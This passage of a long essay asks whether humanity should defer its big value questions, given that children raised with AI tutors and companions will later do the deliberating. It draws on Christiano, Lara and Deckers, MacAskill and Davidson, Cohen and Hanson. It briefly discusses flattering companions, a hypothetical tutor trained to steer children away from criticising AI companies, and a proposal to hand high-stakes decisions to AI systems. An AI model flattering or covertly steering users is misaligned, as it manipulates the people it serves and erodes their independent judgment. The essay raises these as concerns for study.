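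A more modest version would settle the methods and leave the answers open. Forethought suggests that people may find it easier to agree on which AI-based methods of inquiry to trust while nobody knows which side the results will support. Once the results are in, the losing side will have a motive to call the methods unreliable. Institutions also take a long time to earn trust, which is another reason to start early. But agreeing on how to reason about values may be nearly as hard as agreeing on values. Dai comments that viatopia seems to require a breakthrough in understanding how to deliberate about such topics, and that the breakthrough would have to be convincing enough for everyone to end up accepting it.

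The other conclusion is to go on waiting but protect childhood in the meantime. This is much closer to what Stein, Haidt and Grindal ask for, although they disagree about how strict to be. It is also easier to reverse if it proves mistaken. If AI turned out to be harmless, a country could drop its age limit, though some children would have missed useful help, whereas a value that humanity locked in too early might stay forever. The main weakness is enforcement, since many children already use chatbots despite age limits. Protection also has to come early, because a child born in 2026 will be an adult in 2044. A person who accepts all the warnings therefore has good reason to want stricter rules for AI products. They would have reason to hurry the value questions only if such rules failed and the damage was also worse than the errors that waiting might correct.

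### Shielding deliberation from competition

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed separating *deliberation*, in which people think, talk and learn from one another about what they want, from *competition*, such as making money, fighting wars and running political campaigns. Competition pushes people towards whatever ideas help them win, so separating the two could answer part of the argument against deferral. In Christiano's example, Alice and Bob have AI systems that reliably do what they intend compete for them. The systems earn money and keep them safe while they work out what they value, and afterwards Alice and Bob decide how to use what the systems have gained.

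Competition also causes much of what Haidt and Grindal fear, since companies make money by keeping children engaged. Christiano wants to separate the question of what to do under uncertainty and disagreement from the question of which AI design is most profitable. A society that kept the two separate would presumably not let the market for AI companions shape the people who will later settle its deferred value questions.

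But the shield might arrive too late for the children concerned. Companies already sell AI companions, and no such shield exists. Christiano notes that if Alice and Bob compete first and deliberate later, or leave deliberation to their descendants, the years of competition will have changed them. The moral change he trusts most involves people talking, refining their norms and "raising new generations one after another", so his proposal would need to cover childhood. He also admits that he has no clean answer to persuasion, because people learn from the same conversations in which others can manipulate them.

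In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai raised the opposite worry. People may deliberate as well as they do only because those who did it badly lost out to competitors, and in that case shielding deliberation from competition would remove the pressure to do it well. Christiano agreed that competition provides a useful check and found it scary to lose, but he still favoured decoupling the two on balance.

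The two also guessed how much of the future's potential value humanity will lose by deliberating badly. Dai thought it was "easily" more than 50%. Christiano guessed 10% from easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, and a further 10% from hard ones. He thought the most dangerous easy failure was locking in a poor view. He still rated the problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment, and thought it received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment.

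Neither man derived his figure from data, and neither was estimating the effect of an AI childhood. They disagreed mainly about whether societies get stuck. Christiano saw little empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding. Dai conceded that he had no direct evidence of it, but said he could already see severe backsliding. His examples included people close to him who had become certain that a US presidential election was stolen and could not be talked out of it. Those people grew up long before chatbots, so if Dai is right about how badly such adults deliberate, settling the hard questions now would leave those questions to people he already distrusts.

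## The view that good AI tutors would make better deliberators

Children raised without chatbots don't always develop good judgment, and people who are hopeful about AI tutors think a patient, fair-minded machine could teach it better than many parents and schools do. Most of them write about education, not about deferring value questions. If they are right, the adults of 2080 could be better able than those of the 2020s to answer the hard value questions, and generational turnover would be a reason to wait.

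### A private tutor for every child

In The Intrinsic Perspective's *Why we stopped making Einsteins*, Erik Hoel describes what he calls aristocratic tutoring. For centuries, rich families paid scholars, who often lived with them, to spend long hours with one child, discussing ideas as well as teaching facts. Marcus Aurelius had seventeen tutors, and Bertrand Russell didn't attend school until he was 16. Hoel thinks the practice helped produce many of history's great minds, but admits it was deeply unfair. Writing in 2022, he wondered whether AI tutors might one day bring it to everyone else.

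Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, spoke in a 2023 talk of giving every student on the planet a personal AI tutor, Youth Today reports. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects each child's tutor to be "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable", as quoted in Fast Company Middle East. In RealClearEducation's *Every Child Deserves an AI Tutor* (2025), a parent of two small girls wants them to have something like the Primer in Neal Stephenson's science fiction. The Primer notices a child's missteps and turns her everyday life into quests.

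It is much less clear that tutoring makes people better at moral questions. Hoel is trying to explain genius, and the psychiatrist Scott Alexander disputes even that explanation in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Hoel On Aristocratic Tutoring*. Hoel also cites a 1980s finding that the average tutored student did better than 98% of a conventional class, but that finding was about schoolwork. An excellent tutor can also pass on a terrible moral view. Aristotle, who tutored Alexander the Great, defended slavery.

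The philosopher John Stuart Mill's childhood is a more encouraging, if odd, case. His father taught him under strict daily supervision, kept him away from children his own age, and wanted him to carry on the cause of utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever produces the most happiness. Many people would call that indoctrination, yet Mill became a famous defender of open argument. In his autobiography he wrote that Charles Austin, a slightly older friend, was the first person of intellect he had met as an equal.

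Hoel quotes that passage in a later essay, *Sticky humans in a post-AGI world* (The Intrinsic Perspective), where he explains why he is less excited about AI tutors than he was. Children know that an adult's attention is limited, and he thinks they will never value a machine's time as highly. They also copy how an admired adult thinks, and keep the habit long after they have forgotten the lessons. He would now rather use AI to help human tutors than to replace them.

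### Parents who choose AI on purpose

*Why We're Surrounding Our Kids with AI* describes a household that already follows the hopeful view. Malcolm and Simone Collins, entrepreneurs who campaign for higher birth rates, had four children and a fifth on the way when they wrote it. They teach the children at home and have created two apps for them. Parrhesia.io arranges skills from primary school to postgraduate level in a tree, with an AI tutor at each point that draws answers out of the child instead of lecturing. Wizling.ai holds conversations with children who can't read yet. The Collinses prefer AI companions to human ones for their children, except for siblings.

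They still want their children to experience conflict with other people, so they favour rough play and unsupervised quarrels between siblings. They think adults who step in deprive children of the chance to settle things themselves. They plan to apprentice the children to skilled professionals later. Having siblings partly answers Grindal's worry about companions that never refuse or leave, since siblings do both all the time, but an only child with the same apps would not have that experience at home.

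The Collinses' evidence for AI companions is weaker. They cite a test of social intelligence on which ChatGPT-4 beat every psychologist, and studies in which users of the companion app Replika felt less lonely. Neither finding shows that talking to a companion improves a child's judgment. The Collinses also take people's grief when companion apps shut down as a sign of how deep the relationships go, but Stein could cite the same grief as evidence of harm.

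### A machine that asks for reasons

The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers set out a detailed plan for an AI moral educator in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019), before ChatGPT existed. They begin by rejecting machines that tell people what is right. They argue that no moral theory has enough support to be built into such a machine. The machine would also freeze the moral views of its time, as one built in the nineteenth century might have done with views about slavery and women. And people who merely obeyed it would lose the skill of judging for themselves.

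They also criticise a milder design, in which the user ranks her values and the system recommends whatever fits them. She never has to understand how her values lead to the advice, so if the machine stopped working, her decisions might be little better than before she used it. She would also have little reason to question the values she started with.

Lara and Deckers propose a Socratic assistant instead, in effect a tutor for moral questions. The user gives the first answer and makes the final decision. In between, the assistant checks her facts, asks what she means by her words, and looks for contradictions and bad logic. It tells her what the main ethical theories and common opinion hold. It can also use sensors to warn her when she is too tired or hungry to decide well. Once she has decided, it advises her on how to carry out her decision.

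In an invented example, Maya, who is twelve, has promised to help her friend Priya run a stall at the school fair, but then someone invites her to a water park on the same day. She tells the assistant that she is going to cancel because Priya won't mind. The assistant asks how she knows, and Maya admits that she hasn't asked. She then says that a promise doesn't count when something much better comes up. The assistant asks whether Priya could drop her for the same reason, and Maya says no, that would be mean. The assistant points out that her rule would allow it, and asks whether she wants to change the rule or can name a difference between the two cases. Maya says that Priya has two other helpers. The assistant asks whether they are certain to come, and adds that most people think you should ask to be let off a promise before you break it. Maya decides to call Priya and to go to the water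 park only if Priya agrees.

A tutor that gives answers might have told Maya to keep her promise, and a sycophantic companion might have told her she deserved a day out. Here she saw for herself that she had been guessing about Priya and using a rule she wouldn't accept from anyone else. If she had still chosen to cancel, the assistant would have left that choice to her.

Lara and Deckers share some of Stein's doubts about machines. They think a computer lacks the emotional sensitivity that moral judgment requires, and they doubt that anything people build could have it. Stein concludes that machines should stay out of children's upbringing as much as possible, while Lara and Deckers conclude only that people must do the judging. They think a machine can still help by asking good questions.

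But the assistant's questions rest on moral assumptions, even though Lara and Deckers want algorithms that keep it from favouring any moral theory. Asking whether Priya could do the same to Maya assumes that moral rules apply to everyone alike. Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to press people to bring all their judgments under one ultimate criterion, which many philosophers deny exists. An adult might notice these assumptions and object, but a twelve-year-old probably wouldn't. The proposal was not designed for people whose values are still forming.

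Maya might also go to the water park even though she sees that she ought to keep her promise. Lara and Deckers accept that the assistant can't directly fix a weak will, though they hope that good arguments will gradually change what people care about. They expect people to trust a machine with a good record more than a human adviser, and suggest that a personality resembling the user's would increase that trust. Such a personality would make the assistant more persuasive whether or not its questions were good, and more like the companions that worry Haidt and Grindal.

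### Who chooses the tutor's character

The character a company gives an AI tutor shapes which questions it asks and when it lets a matter drop. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) uses "character" for the stable dispositions that affect how an AI system behaves in ethically significant situations. Companies set these dispositions through training, standing instructions, and filters on output. They have more choice over a tutor's character than any school system has had over its teachers. The paper compares today's AI companies to an employer who picks the future workforce for all of humanity from a range of personalities far wider than the human one.

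MacAskill and Davidson would like AI systems to encourage people to think carefully about their values, to avoid party politics and to share important new ethical arguments. They imagine JosephAI, a chatbot that helps Mormons maintain their faith. One version never challenges the faith and helps users cut off friends who disagree. Another helps them live by their religion but acknowledges tensions in its teachings and continues to present other worldviews.

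The example gets harder when the user is a child, because parents usually choose how to raise her. Mormon parents might want the first version and regard passing on their faith as their right. A company that sold only the second would be overruling them. The Collinses have avoided this problem by making their own tutors, but according to The Independent, their domestic choices are part of an effort to design a culture that will outlast the present civilisation.

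In Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, MacAskill and Davidson go further and argue that AI systems should sometimes act for other people's benefit without being asked. They compare this to a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash even though it will delay him. A tutor like this would bring up Priya's feelings even if Maya only wanted help wording an excuse. MacAskill and Davidson recognise that a company could use such behaviour to spread its own values or protect its interests, so they would restrict it to uncontroversial aims, which rules out steering people on abortion, for example. They also want companies to publish their systems' characters in a form that outsiders can check.

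Restricting AI tutors to uncontroversial aims causes a problem for deferral. A tutor that taught only uncontroversial values would pass on the shared errors of the 2020s to the people who are supposed to find them. Few free Athenians, for example, would have complained about a tutor that took slavery for granted. To help, a tutor would also have to teach children to question uncontroversial values, including the ones its makers had given it.

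Companies may not build such a tutor. MacAskill and Davidson concede that competition may favour sycophantic AI and that users can often get around a system's character. But they argue that rival chatbots already differ in character and still succeed, and that most users wouldn't switch because of an occasional prompt to reflect. People's expectations also depend on the systems they used first, so early choices could last. These arguments are plausible for a general assistant that sometimes raises an ethical point, but a Socratic tutor almost always withholds the answer the child wants, and she can usually get it at once from another chatbot.

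### Compared with the upbringing children have now

AI tutors shouldn't be held to the standard of an ideal parent. Some parents neglect their children, teach them to despise other groups, or punish any question about the family's religion or politics. Lara and Deckers point out that lying, corruption and racism persist despite efforts to improve people through religion, literature and education. A child whom no adult asks "why do you think that?" could gain a lot from an AI tutor that does, even if it is much worse than Hoel's tutors.

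At present few children use anything like the Socratic assistant. When Nautilus published an interview about it, no company had developed one commercially, although some had contacted Lara. Schools that offer guided tutors have trouble getting children to use them. Khan said in 2026 that his company's tutor, Khanmigo, had been "a non-event" for many students, according to the Miami Herald's *Khan Academy's founder says AI tutoring revolution hasn't come for education, yet*. A later study found that middle school students rarely used Khanmigo when it was optional. Chalkbeat's *Do kids actually use AI tutors* reports that students tried to talk it into giving them the correct answers. The researchers suggested that human attention may be the key ingredient, and Hoel now thinks something similar.

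General chatbots, which children use far more, could do some of this if companies gave them a suitable character. Forethought's *AI for decision advice* reports that leading AI systems, when given sample questions, pointed out missing ethical considerations less often than its author wanted. This is one person's judgment of sample answers, but it suggests that the character MacAskill and Davidson hope for won't appear without deliberate effort.

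If companies did succeed, they would gain influence over the people who later deliberate. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed with his host, Rob Wiblin, that a few people inside AI companies currently decide how these systems use their discretion. Wiblin said that many adults find it creepy for an AI model to weigh their request against an agenda of making them better people. The idea is less strange in a classroom, because parents and teachers already try to make children better people. But a dogmatic father influences only his own children, who will meet people with other fathers, while one company's tutor could influence millions of people who later have to check one another's reasoning. The tutor might therefore be better for each child than the average parent and still make the group's deliberation worse.

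### What the hopeful view predicts

Lara and Deckers' complaint about advice-giving machines suggests that a good test of an AI tutor is how well children reason without it. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) argues that AI could do better than human moral instruction only if it increased people's capacity to decide reflectively for themselves. If a Socratic tutor does this, its former users should reason better about moral problems they haven't seen before. They should give reasons for their views, notice contradictions and change their minds when someone offers a better argument. Researchers could randomly assign children to a Socratic tutor, an answer-giving tutor or regular discussions with an adult, and test them all months after the lessons ended. They would also need to watch how the children behaved, since Maya could learn to argue well about promises and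 still leave Priya alone at the stall.

A fair tutor should improve children's reasoning without choosing their conclusions. Suppose two companies with different values offered Socratic tutors. Their pupils should get better at arguing about questions such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, but neither group should drift towards the opinions of the company behind its tutor. Some change of opinion would be fine, because good arguments ought to change minds. A consistent difference of opinion between the two groups would suggest that at least one tutor was passing on its maker's answers.

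The comparison with bad upbringings also implies that children who are neglected or forbidden to ask questions will gain the most from AI tutors. But Khan compares Khanmigo to someone sitting at the back of a classroom and waiting for students to ask for help: "Some will; most won't." If the children who ask are mainly those who already like to question things, AI tutors could improve the best deliberators of 2080 and do little for everyone else.

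## The view that a later generation's values have the same authority as ours

The writers who fear AI childhoods and those who welcome them both judge the children against the adults of the 2020s. One can also reject that comparison, because nobody chooses their upbringing. Someone who was 40 in 2026 got her first values from parents, teachers, friends and television, and someone who is 40 in 2080 may have got hers partly from an AI tutor. If unchosen origins discredit values, they discredit both women's values equally. Whether or not they do, replacing one generation with the next would be no loss, and so no reason against deferral.

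### Cohen's twins

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in Montreal, and it bothered him that he was still a radical egalitarian decades later. In *Paradoxes of Conviction*, the first lecture in his book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he imagines identical twins separated at birth. One grows up a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet at 20, each already knows the other's arguments and how to answer them. Then each realises that if the families had been swapped, she would almost certainly hold her sister's faith. Cohen thinks this should make both of them less sure. The problem also applies to people without a twin, because they can easily imagine one.

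Cohen turned the story into an argument. It is irrational to believe one thing over a rival when you know you have no good reason to prefer it, and you have no good reason if you can't justifiably think your grounds are better than the other person's. Many people who hold the beliefs they were brought up with would admit, if pressed, that they differ from people with rival beliefs because of upbringing, not because their own grounds are better. So their beliefs are irrational. Cohen wasn't sure the argument was sound, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with it.

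The problem also arises outside religion and politics. In 1961 Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mainly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate statements that are true just because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from statements that are true because of how the world is. Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, denied that anyone could make this distinction. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and rejected them. But philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly sided with Quine, and Cohen couldn't believe that was a coincidence.

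The same argument applies across generations. Suppose a clinic freezes one of two identical embryos, so one twin is born in 1990 and the other in 2040. When they meet in 2080, the older twin thinks nobody can wrong a chatbot, and the younger, who grew up with one, thinks people can. Each would probably hold the other's opinion if the clinic had frozen the other embryo instead. The older twin can object that her sister only thinks this because a machine raised her, but her sister can make a very similar objection.

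Cohen allows that someone brought up to believe the earth is round needn't worry that a different upbringing would have made him a flat-earther, because his evidence is overwhelming. The problem arises only when neither side has better grounds and neither can show independently that the other's upbringing was defective. So the older twin could still win the argument, but she would need evidence about what growing up with AI does to people's judgment.

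### What the replies change

Several philosophers think Cohen's conclusion is too strong. In a reply also titled *Paradoxes of Conviction*, Boot distinguishes what first caused a belief from what sustains it now. Upbringing may have caused the belief, but its rationality depends on whether the person's present reasons hold up. People sometimes reason their way out of beliefs they were raised with, as David Hume did with his family's Presbyterianism. Boot also finds it odd to say that Quine and his Oxford opponents could disagree rationally while their students could not. A reviewer in New Left Review likewise found the charge of irrationality "rather strained".

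On Boot's account, the adults of 2080, like those of 2026, would be entitled to values that had survived their own reflection, whatever kind of tutor had first taught them those values. But Boot also grants that upbringing partly shapes how people reflect. This is a serious problem for AI tutors in particular, because a tutor that taught a child a bad belief could also have taught her the habits she later uses to check it.

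White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, thinks Cohen should be troubled by the fact that clever, well-informed philosophers disagree with him, and that the history of his belief adds nothing to this. If White is right, the twins should take each other's opinions seriously and disregard the clinic. This slightly favors waiting, because only people in 2080 will be able to read the arguments from both the 2020s and their own time.

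In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) disagrees with White and gives the most useful rule for comparing generations. In one of her cases, you volunteer for an experiment, look at some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps elderly patients. The experimenters then tell you they used hidden images to push half of the volunteers towards a particular reading of the data, but they won't say which half you were in. You have to become less confident, and you can't avoid this by replying that pet therapy works, so you must have been in the half that wasn't influenced. An experimenter doesn't have to become less confident just because somebody could have primed her too, since she has no evidence that anyone did.

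Vavova's rule is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or the arguments for it. The older twin therefore can't use her sister's sympathy for chatbots as proof that chatbots damaged her sister's judgment, because that sympathy is what they disagree about. She could use a finding that people who had the same tutor as children miss contradictions in arguments about zoning or football. The rule also applies to the older twin's own values, since MacAskill's point that past societies were confident and badly wrong gives people in the 2020s a reason to doubt themselves.

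An unchosen upbringing does not by itself discredit anyone's values. But particular defects in an upbringing can discredit the values it produced, and one generation may have more of those defects than another, so we need not discount either every generation or none. Philosophers have proposed at least three tests for when an upbringing gives reason to discount someone's reflection. All three can be applied to a child who had an AI tutor, though none was written for that case.

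### Would she have resisted it?

John Christman's test of autonomy concerns how a desire developed. In the version Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to its development and didn't resist it, or wouldn't have resisted it if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance also must not come from something that inhibits self-reflection.

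Suppose a woman has wanted to be a doctor since she was nine, and at 30 she learns that her parents had paid her teachers to praise her only when she talked about medicine. Her ambition passes the test if she would have put up with this and fails if she would have resisted it, even though she may love the work and not want to leave it.

Suppose that when Maya, the twelve-year-old with the Socratic assistant, is 40, the company that made the assistant publishes its old training documents. If they show that the assistant asked every child the same fair questions, she probably won't mind. If they show that the company trained it to change the subject whenever a child criticised AI companies, she might well be furious, and she would have reason to distrust her own warm feelings about those companies.

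But Maya judges her upbringing by values she got from it. A companion that flattered her for ten years may have left her thinking that friends are supposed to flatter, so she would look back on it fondly. Christman's extra condition catches this case only if someone can show that the flattery inhibited her reflection. His later *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* takes up the objection that his approach seems to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve.

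But children raised entirely by people have this difficulty too, and in one respect theirs is worse, because they have no transcript of what their parents praised. A company can store a tutor's conversations and publish its instructions, so Maya could in principle check parts of her upbringing that her mother could never check in her own.

### Did it bypass her judgment?

To decide whether a person's values are autonomous, Alfred Mele looks at whether the process that produced them bypassed her capacity to assess reasons and control her own mental life. In his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Ann is a philosophy professor who works extremely hard and has come to value that life for herself. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things as well. Their dean wants another Ann, so he has Beth brainwashed until her values match Ann's. Mele counts only Ann's values as autonomous, even if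 Beth later thanks the dean.

Small children complicate this test because they have little judgment to bypass. DiPaolo and Simpson (2016), in *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, discuss a parent who sternly tells a toddler not to touch the stove. The parent can't reason with her. They consider bypassing her reason harmless in this case because it is unavoidable and doesn't stop her from learning to reason later. They object to *unnecessarily* bypassing a child's capacity for rational thought or stunting its growth, for example by teaching her from an early age that anyone who stops believing in God will be damned.

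DiPaolo and Simpson list five practices that mark indoctrination:

- discouraging critical questions about a belief
- treating the belief as a matter of loyalty to a group
- teaching children to trust those who share the belief and distrust those who reject it
- attaching pride to accepting it and shame or fear to rejecting it
- repeating it far more than learning requires

Indoctrination comes in degrees and can happen without anyone intending it. For example, a company could train an AI tutor to keep children happy and accidentally produce one that uses some indoctrinating practices.

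They also explain why a person should discount beliefs acquired this way. A Christian who looks at indoctrination around the world will see that it mostly produces belief in other religions or atheism, which she thinks are false. So by her own standards the method usually misleads, and she should be less confident of anything she learned through it. The argument is convincing for whole religions and ideologies but weaker for ordinary moral lessons, since parents nearly everywhere use shame and repetition to teach children not to steal.

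How an AI tutor does on this test depends on its design. The Socratic assistant passes easily, because it encourages the questions that indoctrination discourages. The version of JosephAI that never challenges its user's faith fails badly. Strict households that never challenge a child's faith also fail badly, and many adults alive today grew up in one. A sycophantic companion is harder to classify. It has no doctrine to pass on, so it doesn't indoctrinate in DiPaolo and Simpson's sense, but it could still keep a child from learning to doubt her first reactions.

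### Did it close off her options?

In his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future", Joel Feinberg judges how adults treat a child by what she can still choose when she grows up. A child cannot yet use some rights, such as the right to choose a career or a religion, so adults hold them in trust for her. Adults can violate these rights by closing off the choices before she is old enough to make them.

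Feinberg discusses Amish parents in Wisconsin who refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade. The US Supreme Court sided with the parents in 1972. Feinberg worries about education that prepares a child for only one way of life. A contented Amish farmer might approve of how her parents raised her and give good reasons for staying, so she could pass the other two tests even though she never had much chance of becoming an engineer.

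An AI tutor could open up many more options for a child in an isolated village than any local teacher could, but it could also close some off without anyone forbidding them. Suppose a tutor notices that a seven-year-old likes horses, builds her lessons around them for the next ten years, and writes most of her essays. At 18 she is legally free to study law, but she has never followed an argument that wasn't about horses, and she can't write without help.

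Every upbringing rules out some options, however. A child who grows up speaking only Danish will never be as fluent in Mandarin as she could have been. Feinberg's test therefore needs a list of the options that matter, and people in 2026 and 2080 might choose different ones. Still, people who favor deferral should find the test attractive, since they also want to keep options open.

All three tests assess particular upbringings, and many people alive in 2026 would fail at least one of them. The tests would support a case against deferral only with evidence that a larger share of adults will fail in 2080 than would today. The surveys of children's AI use don't measure anything like that.

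### Hanson's objection to the long reflection

The argument so far depends on humanity being able to leave the big questions open for generations. The economist Robin Hanson doubts this. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that practically irreversible change is normal, because many small choices in the same direction add up within a few decades to something people could undo only with enormous difficulty. He thinks preventing such change for centuries would take far more coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government.

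Hanson also expects the long reflection to change the people who live under it. They would get used to a static world of discussion about values, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. Children born in its second century would also get their values from an unusual environment, as children with AI tutors do, so waiting longer would not produce a neutral population to do the reflecting.

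Defenders reply that a reflection needs to block only steps that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson answers that reversibility depends on how hard a choice is to undo, and that it isn't clear any choice short of extinction is strictly irreversible. Ord's version, in which ordinary life and progress mostly continue, avoids some of this criticism. But somebody would still have to stop a company or country that wanted to start settling other stars early.

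Hanson is also less attached to present values than most people who favor deferral. He has said he would prefer even an unregulated world of emulated human minds to endless reflection. A critic who rejects that preference still has to explain how anyone would enforce the deferral.

### Hanson's fear of cultural drift

Hanson has a separate worry that makes generational turnover look more dangerous. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he argues that humans succeed by copying one another, and that selection among cultures has tended to preserve habits that work. For this to continue, there must be enough different cultures, the bad ones must sometimes die out, and norms must not change too fast.

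Hanson thinks technology and business practices still evolve well, but deeper norms no longer do. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures have collapsed into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single elite world culture. Cultures rarely die now because of peace and wealth, and activists change norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with whether the new norms help a culture survive. He sees falling birth rates as a symptom of this problem. He expects population and innovation to decline until the descendants of high-fertility groups such as the Amish build a new civilisation.

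If Hanson is right, a generation can inherit worse values than its parents had even if every child learns to reason well and no one manipulates her. Neither generation would have chosen its values, but the parents' values would have come through much more cultural selection. AI tutors could affect how much cultural variety there is. A handful of tutors used worldwide would reduce it further, whereas families who build their own, as the Collinses have, would add to it.

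However, *worse* here means less likely to last, not morally worse, and slaveholding societies lasted for centuries. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose perspective drift is a problem, since the Amish replacing a liberal culture would just be selection at work. Hanson appears to have replied that people value things about their culture that would disappear with it, and that Romans who liked theirs should have wanted to prevent its fall. That gives someone who holds today's values a good reason to resist drift, but it assumes that those values deserve to survive. His forecast of collapse is also shaky. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that Charles Jones, whose model of population and innovation Hanson relies on, says his own results are not a forecast.

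### Inheriting values is not improving them

Even if the values of 2080 are as good as those of 2026, this supports deferral less than it seems to, because the point of waiting is to get better answers. Replacing one set of people with another that is equally likely to be right gains nothing. If the answers do improve, arguments, evidence or institutions must have improved them, not the change of generation itself.

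Every generation can look back and see values getting closer to its own, whichever way they have moved. This makes generational turnover look like progress, whether or not it is. Many communists of the 1920s expected their grandchildren's generation to be communist, and most of them would have been disappointed.

The best argument for generational turnover is that young people are less attached to old opinions. Someone who has defended a view for forty years seldom drops it, while a newcomer can compare it with the alternatives without risking a reputation. If good reasons persuade people even slightly more often than bad ones, the effect could accumulate over several generations. But the newcomers must be able to assess reasons, which requires an upbringing that passes something like Mele's test.

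The argument also changes if there are no moral facts. Vavova notes that the split between Oxford and Harvard suggests an error only if there is a fact about who is right. Without moral facts, the twins of 1990 and 2040 may differ the way people differ about music, with neither mistaken. The older twin then has no reason to think her sister's values are worse, except by her own standards. But she also has no reason to let those values settle the deferred questions. She might oppose deferral simply because she wants the future to reflect her own values.

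Another kind of authority doesn't depend on being right. A badly brought-up adult still has a vote, and the people of 2080 will have a right to run their own society regardless of how they acquired their values. But the answers to the deferred questions would bind everyone born afterwards. The people of 2180 will have the same right, and a permanent decision in either 2026 or 2080 would take it away from them.

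## The view that turnover will not matter because reflection will be quick or people will live on

The dispute over AI childhoods matters for deferral only if people raised with AI end up answering the hard value questions, and they may not. AI systems could finish the reflection within a few years, while today's adults are still in charge. Medicine could keep those adults alive for centuries. Or the rules could count only the people or values that existed at the transition to advanced AI.

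### Reflection in weeks or years

Will Aldred (2024), in *Long Reflection Reading List*, reports that some people now take seriously the idea of a reflection lasting just weeks. They expect large numbers of very fast AI systems to do most of the thinking, so elapsed time would be a poor measure of how much thinking had happened. Their discussions were private, so outsiders can't assess their reasons. *For A Deep Reflection* similarly suggests that as computing gets cheaper and AI improves, AI-assisted reflection might at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000.

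A delay that short would nearly remove the worry about turnover. In the simple model, the share of adults raised with AI is zero after 5 years, in 2031, because the oldest of them will be 15. After 15 years it is (15 − 8)/65, or 11%. Counting everyone who was 15 or under in 2026 raises the two figures to 3% and 18%. On the original count, people raised with AI would not become a majority until about 2067, and they could not by themselves block a decision that needed a two-thirds majority until about 2056.

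But these delays are measured from 2026, and the reflection starts only after the transition. If the transition came in 2036, a 15-year reflection would end in 2051, when the share would be 26%.

Quick reflection also requires AI systems that are good at moral philosophy. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives "maybe 60% odds" that the world could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions, but does not say when. It identifies the main difficulty as the lack of a general way to verify answers to philosophical questions. A mathematician can check an AI system's proof, but there is no comparable check on an argument that bliss matters more than variety. People would have to trust the conclusion or work through the argument themselves. Since they would read and argue no faster than before, a reflection that they followed would probably take much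 longer than weeks.

In a guest post for Forethought, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that humanity should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than locking in current values or keeping humans in control. Turnover would then hardly matter, because people of any generation would decide little. But a fairly small number of adults at AI companies would have chosen the systems' starting values, which would matter a great deal.

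If humanity instead consulted all adults in 2031, the 1.45 billion people who were 10 or under in 2026 would have no say, although they would live with the result longest. Elections exclude children too, but children can reverse the result by voting in a later election, which they could not do with a permanent decision about the stars.

### When a short delay keeps getting longer

Reflection that people meant to finish in five years might take much longer. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a temporary hold on power can become permanent. A world government that is secure for 10 years uses them to secure itself for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40.

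A pause for reflection could grow in a similar way, even if nobody planned it. Since nobody can verify the answers, whoever dislikes the emerging conclusion can always ask for more time, often with good reason. Whoever governs during the pause may also be in no hurry to end it. If a 5-year pause were extended by 10 years and then by another 20, it would last 35 years. If it started in 2026, 42% of adults would have been raised with AI by the end.

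A strict deadline would prevent this, but it could force a permanent choice before anyone understood the questions well enough. Five years of very good AI-assisted thinking might find the moral errors of the 2020s, but a deadline would not guarantee that it did.

### If today's adults don't die

The adults of 2026 could also take part in a long reflection if they lived long enough. MacAskill thinks a burst of AI-driven technological progress could greatly extend human lifespans or remove biological limits on them. He bases this on the general speed of progress he expects and doesn't offer medical evidence that ageing is close to treatable. He also considers digital minds, including copies of living people, which would not age.

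Longer lives would reduce turnover less than one might think, because new people would keep arriving. Suppose, unrealistically, that nobody died after 2026 and births continued at the same rate. In the simple model, the 73 age groups from 10 to 82 would all survive, and T − 8 groups of adults raised with AI would have joined them after T years. The newcomers' share would be

(T − 8) / (T + 65)

After 50 years this share is 37%, compared with 65% if people die at 82. It reaches half after 81 years, in 2107. In reality it would reach half sooner, because more people are now born each year than there are people at most older ages. Longer lives would keep today's adults in the discussion for as long as it lasted, but they would remain a majority only if birth rates also fell.

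A life-extending treatment that arrived in 2050 would come too late for most people who were 70 in 2026. If it was expensive at first, the survivors from 2026 would come mainly from rich families and countries, so they would poorly represent the generation whose values they were supposed to preserve.

Keeping the same people in charge could also entrench bad values. MacAskill calls death a "natural brake" on the persistence of any set of values or power structure. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Ordinary people who lived much longer could also slow moral change, though much less dramatically. Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks the same may be true of morality. *For A Deep Reflection*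 points out that settlers who left for other stars sixty years ago would have taken segregation with them. If all the adults of that time were still alive and voting, reformers would have had to persuade many people who have in fact died.

A treatment for ageing could make people more flexible if they become set in their ways because their brains age, but it probably wouldn't help if the cause is having spent forty years defending an opinion.

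### Votes only for people alive at the transition

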